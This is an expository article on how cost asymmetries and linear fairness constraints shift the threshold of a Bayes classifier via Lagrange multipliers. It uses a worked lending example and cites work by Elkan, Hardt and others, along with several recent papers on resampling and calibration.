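# Cost-sensitive and fairness-constrained Bayes classifiers: how Lagrange multipliers shift decision thresholds

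## Class probabilities, classifiers and constraints

A lender has a repayment probability for each loan applicant and must decide whom to accept. This task is a binary classification problem, and a rule that turns an applicant's details into a yes or a no is a classifier. To make as few errors as possible, the lender should accept everyone who is more likely than not to repay. This rule is the simplest case of a Bayes classifier, the rule with the lowest possible risk when the true probabilities are known. But few lenders care only about the number of errors. A default may cost far more than a lost customer, and the law or the lender's own policy may require that two groups of applicants fare alike by some measure. In many of these cases the best rule still compares the repayment probability with a threshold, but the threshold is no longer 1/2. When a group requirement shifts the threshold,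 the size of the shift depends on a number from constrained optimisation called the Lagrange multiplier.

### The rule that makes the fewest errors

Call what the lender observes about an applicant, such as income and credit history, the features x. The label Y equals 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if the applicant would default. The group A, here also 0 or 1, records a characteristic such as sex or race. Capital letters stand for the features, group and label of a random applicant, P stands for probability, and a vertical bar means "given". The class probability is then

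η(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

or, when the lender also knows the group,

η(x,a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a).

*Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, compares this function to a table that lists how often people with the same features turn out positive. The probability therefore depends on what the lender records. If the lender starts to collect employment histories, the same applicant moves to a different row of the table, with a different η. The chapter also points out the set-up's large assumption that the decision does not influence the outcome. Real decisions often do influence it. For example, a prediction that a student will drop out may prompt help that keeps the student enrolled.

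A classifier is a function f(x,a) that gives the probability of a positive prediction, and Ŷ denotes the prediction. An ordinary yes-or-no rule uses only the values 0 and 1. A randomised rule uses values in between for some inputs, like tossing a weighted coin for those applicants. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) defines decision rules this way for judges who must detain or release defendants before trial. Randomisation is useful when many applicants share exactly the same class probability. A yes-or-no rule with a single threshold must accept all of them or none, so it may be unable to meet a target such as a 30% acceptance rate. A rule is group-aware if it may use both x and a, and group-blind if it may use only x.

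The risk of a classifier is its average loss over the population. If every mistake counts as a loss of 1 and every correct prediction as 0, the risk is simply the error rate, R(f) = P(Ŷ ≠ Y). To find the rule that minimises it, take one input and write η and f for the values there. The rule errs when it accepts a defaulter or refuses a repayer, so its chance of error at that input is

f(1 − η) + (1 − f)η

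= η + f(1 − 2η).

When η exceeds 1/2, the factor 1 − 2η is negative and f = 1 gives the smallest value. When η is below 1/2, the factor is positive and f = 0 is best. At exactly 1/2, the choice makes no difference. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) proves the result for general losses in the same way. The decision at each input can be chosen independently, so minimizing each term minimizes the average. Its example is predicting the sex of abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on the shell. Males are in the majority up to eight rings and females from nine, and no rule that uses only the ring count can do better than guessing the majority sex at each count.

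At an input with class probability η, even the best rule errs with probability min(η, 1 − η). The average of this quantity over the population is the lowest achievable error rate, called the Bayes error. More data or a better algorithm cannot reduce the error below this rate, but better features can, because they change η.

An error rate does not distinguish between kinds of mistake. *Classification* gives the example of a classifier that predicts, for every person, no fatal traffic accident in the coming year. It is almost always right and has no value as a measure of risk. Two further rates separate the mistakes:

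true positive rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), the share of repayers whom the lender accepts;

false positive rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), the share of defaulters whom the lender accepts.

If false positives and false negatives have different costs, the threshold moves away from 1/2 even when groups are not considered.

### Four fairness criteria

The statistical criteria of fairness that matter here all require some rate to be the same in both groups. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive prediction:

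P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0).

For the lender this means accepting the same percentage of each group, regardless of repayment rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections, which they credit to earlier work by Dwork and colleagues. A lender could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still satisfy the criterion, as long as the acceptance percentages matched. And if the groups repay at different rates, even a perfect predictor, one that accepts exactly the people who will repay, violates the criterion.

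Their own proposal compares people with the same label. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0).

People who would pay back a loan then have the same chance of getting one in either group, and the criterion asks nothing about people who would default. Predictive equality, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues use in their work on bail, requires equal false positive rates:

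P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0).

Equalised odds requires both of these equalities. A perfect predictor always satisfies it, because its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group. Hardt and colleagues count this as an advantage over demographic parity.

Which of the two error-based criteria protects the applicant or defendant depends on what "positive" means. When a lender codes repayment as the positive class, a false negative denies a loan to someone who would have repaid it. In the bail setting, a positive prediction sends the defendant to jail, so a false positive detains someone who would have committed no violent crime. Likewise, if a credit model codes default as the positive class, a wrongly denied loan is a false positive.

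The names of the fairness criteria vary too. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" in the field, and not much has changed since. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) gives independence and statistical parity as other names for demographic parity, and treats equalised odds as the binary case of separation. It also groups predictive parity with calibration within groups, though one can hold without the other. A score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the cases scored 0.7 are positive. Predictive parity concerns decisions, and requires the share of positive predictions that are correct to be the same in every group. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, point out that even the true class probabilities, which are calibrated in every group, generally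 violate predictive parity once a threshold turns them into decisions.

Exact equality may cost a good deal of accuracy, and most work allows some slack. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, measure the disparity D(f) as the rate in group 1 minus the rate in group 0, and require

|D(f)| ≤ δ,

where the tolerance δ is the largest difference allowed. With δ = 0 the rates must agree exactly. With δ = 0.05 they may differ by five percentage points in either direction. For equalised odds the limit applies to both disparities, so the larger of the two decides whether a rule passes. The constrained optimum is the rule with the lowest risk among all the rules that pass. Some authors compare the rates as a ratio instead, often with 0.8 as the minimum, after the "80% rule" in the legal literature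 on disparate impact. The two conventions can disagree: acceptance rates of 2% and 1% differ by a single percentage point, yet their ratio is only 0.5.

### A population for the worked examples

The following population is invented for illustration and describes no real lender. It has two groups of equal size. In group 1 the class probability is uniform between 0 and 1, so every value u is equally common. In group 0 it has density 2(1 − u), which is highest at 0 and falls in a straight line to nothing at 1, so low values are commoner. The base rate of a group, meaning the share of its members who would repay, is the average class probability:

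group 1: ∫ from 0 to 1 of u du = 1/2

group 0: ∫ from 0 to 1 of 2u(1 − u) du = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

Suppose the lender accepts everyone whose class probability exceeds 1/2. The shares accepted are

group 1: ∫ from 1/2 to 1 of du = 1/2

group 0: ∫ from 1/2 to 1 of 2(1 − u) du = (1 − 1/2)² = 1/4.

For the error rates, an applicant below the threshold is a mistake with probability u and an applicant above it with probability 1 − u:

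group 1: ∫ from 0 to 1/2 of u du + ∫ from 1/2 to 1 of (1 − u) du = 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4

group 0: ∫ from 0 to 1/2 of 2u(1 − u) du + ∫ from 1/2 to 1 of 2(1 − u)² du = 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4.

The Bayes error is thus 25% in each group and overall, but the mix of errors differs. Refusals of people who would have repaid make up half of the errors in group 1 and two thirds in group 0. Dividing by the base rates gives the remaining figures. For instance, accepted repayers are 1/6 of group 0 and all repayers are 1/3, so the true positive rate in that group is 1/2.

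| At threshold 1/2 | Group 1 | Group 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share accepted | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| True positive rate | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| False positive rate | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Share of repayers among the accepted | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.083 |
| Error rate | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.000 |

A lender who knows the probabilities exactly and applies one standard to everybody therefore fails all four criteria at any tolerance below 12.5 percentage points. Applicants with a class probability of 0.7 are treated the same in both groups. The gaps arise because the two groups are distributed differently across the probability levels. A lender who knew every applicant's outcome in advance would close the gaps in the true and false positive rates, but would accept 1/2 of group 1 and 1/3 of group 0, and so would still miss demographic parity by 1/6.

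Other thresholds need no new integrals. If the threshold is θ, the rates are

group 1: share accepted 1 − θ, true positive rate 1 − θ², false positive rate (1 − θ)²

group 0: share accepted (1 − θ)², true positive rate 1 − 3θ² + 2θ³, false positive rate (1 − θ)³.

In this population, the class probabilities are continuously distributed within each group. A deterministic classifier can therefore reach any acceptance rate in either group, so randomised rules are not needed.

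### A price in place of a limit

A limit on disparity undoes the argument that gave the threshold 1/2. Whether the lender may refuse one applicant now depends on how many others the rule accepts, and the inputs no longer separate. A Lagrange multiplier restores the separation by replacing the hard limit with a price. Instead of forbidding a disparity above δ, the lender pays λ for each unit of disparity and looks for the rule with the smallest total

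R(f) + λD(f).

Suppose the lender keeps the 1/2 rule but also accepts, by lottery, one in three of the group 0 applicants it would otherwise refuse. Acceptance in group 0 rises from 25% to 50%, which achieves demographic parity, but most of the additional applicants default, and the overall error rises from 25% to about 31.9%. The lender chooses the rule that minimizes error plus a multiplier λ times the gap in acceptance rates between the groups. At λ = 0.1, this sum is 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.275 for the original rule and 0.319 for the lottery, so the lender keeps the original. At λ = 0.5, the original rule's sum is 0.375, so the lender switches to the lottery. The two sums are equal at a λ of about 0.28. If the lender could choose any rule, it would begin to adjust at any λ above zero, because reclassifying applicants whose probability is very close to 1/2 adds almost no error.

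The right multiplier λ is one at which the rule with the lowest penalized error also respects the limit, and meets it exactly if λ is above zero. If the unconstrained rule already respects the limit, as it does here for demographic parity with δ = 0.25 or more, λ is zero. λ can also be negative, because D(f) is signed and the penalty would have to apply to disparity in the other direction if group 0 had the higher rate. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) uses λ in this way to move the rule from the lowest error towards exact parity. Zeng and colleagues write t for the same quantity.

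The multiplier λ also measures how quickly the best achievable result improves as the constraint loosens. The University of Toronto's *Optimization with an equality constraint* illustrates this with a firm that must by law use equal amounts of two inputs. The firm would earn more with slightly more of one of them, and an inspector offers to overlook a small violation, of size ε, in return for a bribe. The firm will pay at most about λε, because the violation would raise its maximum profit by about that amount. For the lender, likewise, λ is the rate at which the lowest achievable error falls as the tolerance δ grows, wherever that relation is smooth. If λ is 0.2, permitting one more percentage point of disparity would reduce that error by about 0.2 percentage points.

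The Lagrange multiplier makes the decisions for different inputs independent again only if the penalty for disparity is a sum of penalties on individual decisions. Linear constraints meet this condition because they limit the average of f(x,a) times some weight w(x,a). For demographic parity, the weight is 1/P(A = 1) for members of group 1 and −1/P(A = 0) for members of group 0, or +2 and −2 in the example population. Each acceptance in group 1 then increases the penalty, and each acceptance in group 0 reduces it. Equal opportunity and predictive equality are also linear, but their weights depend on the class probability as well. Equalised odds combines two linear constraints and needs two multipliers.

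## How unequal error costs move the threshold

A limit on disparity leaves the lender with a price λ to find. The costs of the two kinds of error are prices that the lender already knows, so they show a shift in the threshold in its simplest form. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive (an accepted defaulter) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (a refused repayer). For an applicant with class probability η, accepting costs (1 − η)C_FP on average and refusing costs ηC_FN. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

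(1 − η)C_FP < ηC_FN, or equivalently η > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the cost parameter c, so the best threshold is θ = c. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, and equal costs return it to 1/2.

Suppose a public lender exists to serve people whom banks overlook, and counts a refused repayer as four times as bad as a default. Its threshold is then θ = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. In the example population, this lender accepts 1 − 0.2 = 80% of group 1 and (1 − 0.2)² = 64% of group 0, compared with 50% and 25% at the threshold 1/2. Its error rate rises from 25% to 35.8%, but most of the errors are now defaults, the less costly error. With a default costing 1 and a refused repayer 4, the average cost per applicant falls from 0.69 to 0.44.

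The costs also change the disparity between groups, even without a fairness constraint. The public lender's gap in acceptance rates narrows from 25 percentage points to 16. A commercial lender with the opposite costs would set θ = 0.8 and accept 20% of group 1 and 4% of group 0. Its gap is also 16 points, but the ratio of its two rates is 0.2, far below the 80% rule, which the public lender just meets with a ratio of 0.8.

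### The full cost matrix

Correct decisions can have costs and benefits of their own, such as the interest on a repaid loan. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, therefore starts from a 2×2 matrix. Write C(i,j) for the cost of predicting i when the true label is j, with gains as negative costs. A positive prediction is at least as good as a negative one when

(1 − η)C(1,0) + ηC(1,1) ≤ (1 − η)C(0,0) + ηC(0,1),

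and solving for η gives the threshold

θ = [C(1,0) − C(0,0)] / [C(1,0) − C(0,0) + C(0,1) − C(1,1)].

Each difference is the extra cost of getting a case wrong rather than right. If correct decisions cost nothing, the formula reduces to θ = c.

Elkan calls a matrix reasonable if both differences are positive, meaning that a mistake always costs more than the correct decision on the same case. If C(1,0) is no larger than C(0,0) but the other difference is positive, accepting a defaulter is no worse than refusing one, and the best policy is to accept everybody. If only the other difference fails to be positive, the best policy is to refuse everybody. Multiplying the whole matrix by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every entry, changes no decision.

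A matrix can satisfy both conditions and still misstate the costs. Elkan's example is the matrix supplied with the German credit data, a widely used set of 1,000 loan applicants. It assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a bad customer, 1 to refusing a good one and 0 to a correct decision. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal ought to be equal. Suppose the bank lends to one good customer and one bad one, and refuses one of each. It gains 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, so its assets fall by 4. If all four customers instead borrow and repay, its assets rise by 4. The two outcomes differ by 8, but under the matrix the difference is only 6.

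This mistake does not change the threshold. A corrected matrix assigns a cost of 0 to any refusal, −1 to a repaid loan and 5 to a default, so approving a loan is worthwhile only when the probability of repayment is above 5/(5 + 1) = 5/6. The faulty matrix gives the same threshold because the formula depends on the difference in cost between approving and refusing the same kind of customer, and those differences are correct. The faulty figures are misleading only when comparing total costs across groups with different shares of good and bad customers.

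### Changing the training data instead of the threshold

Many learning algorithms aim at accuracy and cut at 1/2 by default. Practitioners who want another threshold often leave the cut alone and change the mix of positive and negative examples in the training data. Elkan's first theorem gives the right amount. To make a learner that cuts at θ₀ behave as if it cut at θ, multiply the number of negative examples by

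[θ / (1 − θ)] × [(1 − θ₀) / θ₀].

For the public lender, θ = 0.2 and θ₀ = 1/2, so the factor is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. Suppose 100 past applicants have identical features, and 20 of them repaid while 80 defaulted. Their class probability is 0.2, the point where the lender is indifferent. If the lender deletes three quarters of the defaulters at random, 20 repayers and 20 defaulters remain, so the class probability in the training data becomes 1/2, which is the learner's threshold. The same deletion moves class probabilities above 0.2 to above 1/2 and leaves those below 0.2 under 1/2.

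Class weights have the same effect without deleting anybody. Suppose the training loss counts each positive example w times and each negative example once. With the usual logarithmic loss, the best possible output at an input is then no longer η but

wη / (wη + 1 − η).

With w = 4 and η = 0.2 this is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.8) = 1/2. So if the learner finds the exact probabilities, the lender can move the threshold to 0.2, keep a quarter of the negatives or give the positives a weight of four, and will accept the same applicants each way. (Weights that also depend on the group can serve a fairness constraint.)

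With finite data and imperfect models, the methods give different results. Deleting negatives discards information, while duplicating positives makes a model more likely to memorise them. Elkan also doubted that rebalancing does much for some standard learners. A Bayesian classifier estimates how the features are distributed among positives and, separately, among negatives, then combines the two estimates with the base rate. Changing the mix of examples alters only the base rate, so there is little reason to expect it to improve decisions. The naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent within each class, tends to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so Elkan advises finding a good threshold by experiment.

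For decision trees the argument is mathematical. A tree divides the data by one feature after another, each time choosing the feature whose values v separate the classes best. One measure of how mixed the resulting subsets are is the sum over v of P(v)√(P(1|v)P(0|v)), where 1 and 0 are the classes. By Bayes' rule this sum equals

√(P(1)P(0)) × Σ √(P(v|1)P(v|0)).

The base rates are outside the sum and multiply every feature's score equally, so rebalancing cannot change which feature scores highest. Elkan expects the effect on other common measures to usually be small. Rebalancing still changes the class frequencies at the ends of the branches, but changing the threshold has the same effect without retraining. Pruning, which cuts back a grown tree, is the exception, because when one class is rare, a standard method may reduce the whole tree to a single prediction of the common class. Elkan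 recommends training on the data as they are, without pruning, then smoothing the estimated probabilities and applying the cost formula to them.

Maloof's *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal* reports an experiment in which resampling, moving the threshold and adjusting the cost matrix produced classifiers that lay on a single ROC curve. A ROC curve plots a model's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold changes.

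### When the base rate changes after training

The same arithmetic helps when the mix of cases changes by itself. Suppose a lender trains a model on years in which half of all applicants would have repaid, and uses it in a year when only a third would. Let π be the base rate in training and π′ the base rate in use. A probability p that was correct in training becomes

p′ = pr / (pr + (1 − p)s), with r = π′/π and s = (1 − π′)/(1 − π).

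Here r = 2/3 and s = 4/3, so an applicant with a score of 0.8 has a corrected repayment probability of 2/3. The lender can instead keep the old scores and move the threshold. A cut at 0.2 on the corrected probabilities is the same as a cut at 1/3 on the old scores.

Elkan's proof assumes that only the proportion of repayers to defaulters has changed, and that the people within each group have the same mix of characteristics as before. If the downturn hits one industry, its workers will make up a larger share of defaulters, and the formula will no longer give the right probabilities.

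Some resampling methods break this assumption too. The popular method SMOTE adds artificial members of the rarer class by interpolating between real ones. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tried to undo its effect with the formula above. Liu measured expected calibration error by sorting predictions into ten bins and averaging the gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of positives. The formula did not reduce the error in boosted tree models, which was 0.090 after SMOTE and 0.096 after the correction. Fitting a new increasing curve from scores to outcomes on held-out data reduced it to 0.026. Liu hypothesizes that interpolation changes what the positives look like as well as how many there are.

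### Costs that differ from case to case

A single matrix assumes that every default or fraud costs the same. When the costs depend on the case, the derivation still holds for each case separately, and the threshold becomes a function of the costs. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics* works this out for card payments, with fraud as the positive class. An accepted legitimate payment of a euros earns 2% of a, an accepted fraud loses a plus €20, and refusing a legitimate payment costs €10. Refusing a fraud costs nothing. Elkan's formula then gives

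θ(a) = (10 + 0.02a) / (30 + 1.02a).

The operator should refuse the smallest payments only if the probability of fraud exceeds about 1/3. The threshold falls to 0.09 at €100 and approaches 0.02 for very large payments.

Probabl tested several rules with a logistic regression model on half of a data set covering two days of payments.

| Rule | Profit on the test half |
|---|---|
| Accept every payment | €216,525 |
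| Threshold 0.5 | €235,235 |
| Average of the theoretical thresholds, 0.19 | €236,756 |
| Threshold θ(a) for each payment | €237,032 |
| Single threshold tuned on training data, 0.03 | €238,123 |
| Threshold θ(a), after recalibrating the model | €238,588 |
| Perfect knowledge of every fraud | €251,032 |

Most of the gain comes from using a model at all. If the model's probabilities were exact, the threshold θ(a) would have the highest expected profit of any rule based on the model, but in this test it beat the single tuned threshold only after recalibration. The test half contains 246 frauds, so a few large payments could reverse the ranking of the better rules.

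The operator knows the payment's size when deciding, but decision-makers often have to estimate the costs as well as the probabilities. *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) addresses this problem. A charity choosing whom to write to, for instance, learns the size of a gift only from people who give. Those people are not typical of the mailing list, and the chance of a gift may be related to its size, so an estimate based on past donors alone can be biased for everybody else. Zadrozny and Elkan adapted a correction for this selection bias from the economist James Heckman.

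### Tuning, weighting and resampling on real data

The theoretical threshold relies on good probabilities, so practitioners now often search for the threshold on data instead. A tool in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, repeatedly fits the model on part of the training data, measures the cost of many thresholds on the rest, and keeps the one with the lowest cost. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* applies it to the German credit data, with bad customers as the positive class, a cost of 5 for missing a bad customer and a cost of 1 for refusing a good one. Elkan's formula gives a threshold of 1/6 (the page mistakenly gives 1/5). The tool chose 0.03, and the cost on the test applicants fell from 209 at the default threshold to 143.

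That is a saving of about a third, but refusing all 250 applicants in the test set, 175 of them good, would have cost 175, less than the model cost at 1/2. The gap between 0.03 and 1/6 also suggests that the model's probabilities were miscalibrated. The model used boosted trees, which had a calibration error of 0.082 in Liu's tests, compared with 0.023 for random forests. In SLDS LMU's lecture slides on the same data, with costs of 3 and 1, the best threshold in practice for another boosted-tree model was also far from the theoretical 3/4.

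Tuning the threshold on the model's training data can give misleading results. When the scikit-learn example did this, the tool chose 0.25, and a wide range of thresholds appeared to have almost no cost, because the model had overfit those applicants. The library's user guide, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, therefore reserves tuning an already trained model for new validation data.

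Much of the recent evidence concerns imbalanced data, where positives are rare and many practitioners resample by habit. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained clinical risk models on ten data sets covering 605,842 patients, with and without resampling to equal numbers of each class. They measured ranking by the chance that a model scores a random positive above a random negative. Resampling lowered this chance by 0.002 to 0.01 overall. It also made the predicted probabilities much less accurate. In a model for undiagnosed diabetes, duplicating the positives raised the mean squared error of the probabilities from 0.027 to 0.162 and left the ranking unchanged. The base-rate formula predicts this kind of distortion and can partly correct it, so the lack of improvement in ranking is the stronger argument against resampling. Andersen and colleagues advise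 training on the original data and either tuning the threshold or applying a cost-sensitive rule.

*When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) compared methods on 45 tasks by F1, which combines the true positive rate with the share of positive predictions that are correct. Tuning the threshold alone raised F1 by 0.059 on average, and SMOTE followed by tuning raised it by 0.076. SMOTE's lead came entirely from neural networks, where SMOTE with tuning raised F1 by 0.170. Averaged over the other three model types, the gains were 0.067 for tuning alone, 0.055 for class weights with tuning and 0.044 for SMOTE with tuning. Thirty of the 45 tasks were synthetic, and F1 does not measure cost, so the ranking might differ for a lender with real losses.

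Musayev also found that a model's calibration error did not predict how much it gained from tuning. Even a model with exact probabilities can gain from tuning, because the threshold that maximises F1 is generally not 1/2.

In theory, class weights distort probabilities as much as resampling to the same balance does. In Liu's experiments, however, weights raised the average calibration error only from 0.052 to 0.058, while deleting negatives raised it to 0.186. Liu takes this as a reason to prefer weights, but the weights may have had little effect on the model. The random forests grew their trees to full depth, where most branches end in examples of a single class, and no weight can change a frequency of 0 or 1. F1 at the default threshold also hardly changed, from 0.530 to 0.533. A lender who weighted such a model and kept the threshold at 1/2 would not get the intended shift to an effective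 threshold of 0.2.

Neural networks do respond to class weights, but training with them can harm what the networks learn. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compares networks trained on chest X-rays with one disease weighted 99 times as heavily as any other class against networks trained without weights, whose outputs were adjusted afterwards by the class-weight formula above. For pneumonia, the adjusted networks had a weighted loss about 7% lower, even though the weighted networks had been trained on that loss. With a weight of 99, the best output is 0.92 for a patient whose probability of disease is 0.1, and 0.99 for one whose probability is 0.5. Telling the two patients apart barely improves the loss, so training does little to separate them. The advantage of adjusting afterwards was smaller in the final decisions, and it disappeared for two of the four diseases.

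There is a theoretical case for weighted training over moving the threshold. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves that moving the threshold is optimal with unlimited data if the model family contains the true class probabilities. If it doesn't, some of the model's probabilities must be wrong, and the costs determine where errors matter least. A lender with a threshold of 0.2 needs accurate probabilities near 0.2 but can tolerate errors near 0.7. Weighted training can make a simple model more accurate near the threshold, though a flexible network needs this help less. The paper favours weighted training based on its own experiments.

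The newest comparison, *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), gives each example its own cost. No cost-sensitive training method consistently beat ordinary training on its real data sets, and cost-sensitive training showed a clear benefit only on a synthetic set. Fine-tuning the network that supplied the features reduced costs far more than any cost-sensitive method did with those features fixed.

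## How a constraint becomes a shifted threshold

With a cost matrix, the lender knows its costs in advance. With a limit, it has to work out the cost that the limit implies. Suppose the lender can fund at most 25% of all applicants. At a threshold of 1/2, it would accept 37.5% of the example population, so it must reject some people who would probably repay. The intuitive choice is to reject those with the lowest repayment probabilities. The derivation below confirms this and also covers limits where the right choice is less obvious.

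### From a limit to a threshold

Write E[·] for an average over the population. At a single input the chance of error is η + f(1 − 2η), so the error rate is

R(f) = E[f(1 − 2η)] + E[η].

The second term is the base rate, which no rule can change. A lender that accepts nobody (f = 0 everywhere) errs on every repayer, so its error rate equals the base rate. Accepting an applicant changes the expected number of errors by 1 − 2η, which is a reduction when η is above 1/2.

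A linear constraint limits an average of the same form,

E[fw] ≤ δ,

where the weight w(x,a) is the amount of the limited quantity that one acceptance uses up. For the capacity limit, w = 1 for everybody and δ = 0.25. Adding the constraint to the error with a multiplier λ gives the Lagrangian,

R(f) + λ(E[fw] − δ) = E[f(1 − 2η + λw)] + E[η] − λδ.

The last two terms do not depend on f. The first is an average over inputs, and the choice of f at one input has no effect at any other. The minimum therefore has f = 1 wherever the bracket is negative and f = 0 wherever it is positive. The bracket is negative when

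η > 1/2 + λw/2.

If the two sides are equal, both decisions give the same total, which matters only when many applicants sit exactly on the threshold.

Multiplied out, the rule is to accept when 2η − 1 > λw. The left side is the average reduction in errors from accepting the applicant instead of rejecting them. The right side is the amount w that the acceptance adds to the constrained total, weighted by λ. Under the capacity limit, w is the same for every applicant, so one higher threshold applies to all. If the lender instead limits the total sum it lends, w is the size of the loan and the threshold rises with it. With w in thousands of euros and λ = 0.02, an applicant for €5,000 needs a repayment probability of 0.55 and an applicant for €20,000 needs 0.70. A negative w lowers the threshold, because the acceptance then reduces the constrained total. Under most fairness constraints, w is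 negative for one of the two groups. Zeng and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal for any linear disparity when η and w are continuously distributed.

### Room for a quarter of the applicants

It remains to find λ. A threshold θ accepts 1 − θ of group 1 and (1 − θ)² of group 0. The groups are equally large, so the lender fills its capacity exactly when

(1 − θ) + (1 − θ)² = 0.5.

The solution is θ = (3 − √3)/2, or about 0.634. Since θ = 1/2 + λ/2, the multiplier is λ = 2θ − 1, or about 0.268.

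The lender now accepts 36.6% of group 1 and 13.4% of group 0, and its error rate rises from 25% to 26.6%. It could also have reached an overall acceptance rate of 25% by keeping the threshold at 1/2 and rejecting a random third of the applicants who passed, but its error rate would then have been 30.6%.

The multiplier, 0.268, is the expected number of errors that one more loan would prevent. The last applicant to get a loan has a repayment probability of 0.634, so refusing that person would be a mistake with probability 0.634, and accepting would be a mistake with probability 0.366. The multiplier is the difference between these two probabilities.

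### The missing factor of 1/2

For unequal costs, Zeng and colleagues replace the error rate by the cost-sensitive risk

R_c(f) = c P(Ŷ = 1, Y = 0) + (1 − c) P(Ŷ = 0, Y = 1)

= E[f(c − η)] + (1 − c)E[η].

The same steps now lead to the rule η > c + λw, without the factor of 1/2 in front of λw. The reason is a change of units. A lender with costs C_FP and C_FN gains ηC_FN − (1 − η)C_FP on average by accepting an applicant, and pays λw, so in general its threshold is

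θ = c + λw / (C_FP + C_FN).

The error rate gives each mistake a weight of 1, so the denominator is 2. The risk R_c gives one mistake a weight of c and the other 1 − c, so the denominator is 1. At c = 1/2, R_c is half the error rate, so the multiplier for the capacity limit is 0.134 instead of 0.268, but the threshold is the same. Using a multiplier from one paper in a formula from another therefore requires checking which convention each uses. Even within the 2024 preprint by Zeng and colleagues, the 1/2 is missing from the threshold for demographic parity but present in the accompanying definition of the multiplier.

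Without a limit, the public lender, for which a refused repayer is four times as bad as a default, would accept everyone above 0.2, or 72% of applicants. If it has room for only 25%, its threshold is again 0.634. Every acceptance uses exactly one place, so whatever the costs, the lender does best by giving the places to the applicants most likely to repay. The costs affect only the value of a place, which is 5 × (0.634 − 0.2), or about 2.17 times the cost of a default. The commercial lender, with its threshold of 0.8, would accept only 12% of applicants anyway, so the limit doesn't affect it and its λ is 0.

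### Why no other rule does better

The derivation minimised a penalised total, but the lender wants the lowest error among all rules within the limit. A comparison between two rules closes the gap. Let f* be the threshold rule for some λ ≥ 0, and suppose that it meets the limit exactly, so that E[f*w] = δ. Let f be any other rule within the limit, randomised or not. At every input,

(f* − f)(1 − 2η + λw) ≤ 0,

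because f* is 1, and so at least as large as f, wherever the second bracket is negative, and f* is 0 wherever that bracket is positive. Averaging over the population and rearranging gives

R(f*) ≤ R(f) − λ(δ − E[fw]).

Since f stays within the limit, δ − E[fw] is at least zero. So is λ, and therefore R(f*) ≤ R(f).

The sign of λ matters only in the last step. If the constraint is an equality, the subtracted term is zero for every permitted f, so λ may have either sign. If λ = 0, f* is the unconstrained Bayes classifier and only has to stay within the limit, not meet it exactly. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) uses the same comparison for a different task, choosing which labels to include in a set of plausible labels.

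A limit on disparity requires D(f) to lie between −δ and δ. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, note that each bound has its own multiplier and that the λ in the threshold is the difference between the two multipliers, which is why it can be negative. The proof needs only one bound at a time. If the Bayes classifier has a disparity above δ, the threshold rule that reduces the disparity to exactly δ has the lowest error among all rules with D(f) ≤ δ. These include every rule that satisfies both bounds, so the threshold rule is also optimal under the two-sided limit.

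### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

The comparison argument comes from hypothesis testing. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson looked for the test that rejects a false hypothesis as often as possible while rejecting a true one with probability at most α. For the lender, the hypothesis is that an applicant will default, and rejecting it means granting the loan. The best test thus has the highest true positive rate among all rules with a false positive rate of at most α.

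*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) describes the link between the two problems. Let p₁(x) be the density of the features among repayers and p₀(x) their density among defaulters. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule accepts an applicant when the likelihood ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) exceeds the cutoff k that makes the false positive rate equal α.

The generalised lemma, which Zeng and colleagues take from statistics textbooks, allows any number of linear constraints. Let φ₀, φ₁, …, φₘ be functions of the input, and suppose the aim is to make E[fφ₀] as large as possible while keeping each E[fφᵢ] at or below a limit δᵢ. Consider a rule that predicts positive where

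φ₀ > λ₁φ₁ + … + λₘφₘ

and negative where the left side is smaller. If this rule meets every limit with equality, no other rule that does so has a larger E[fφ₀]. If, in addition, none of the multipliers is negative, then no rule within the limits has a larger E[fφ₀]. The proof is the one above with a sum of prices in place of λw. Setting φ₀ = 2η − 1 and φ₁ = w gives back the shifted threshold.

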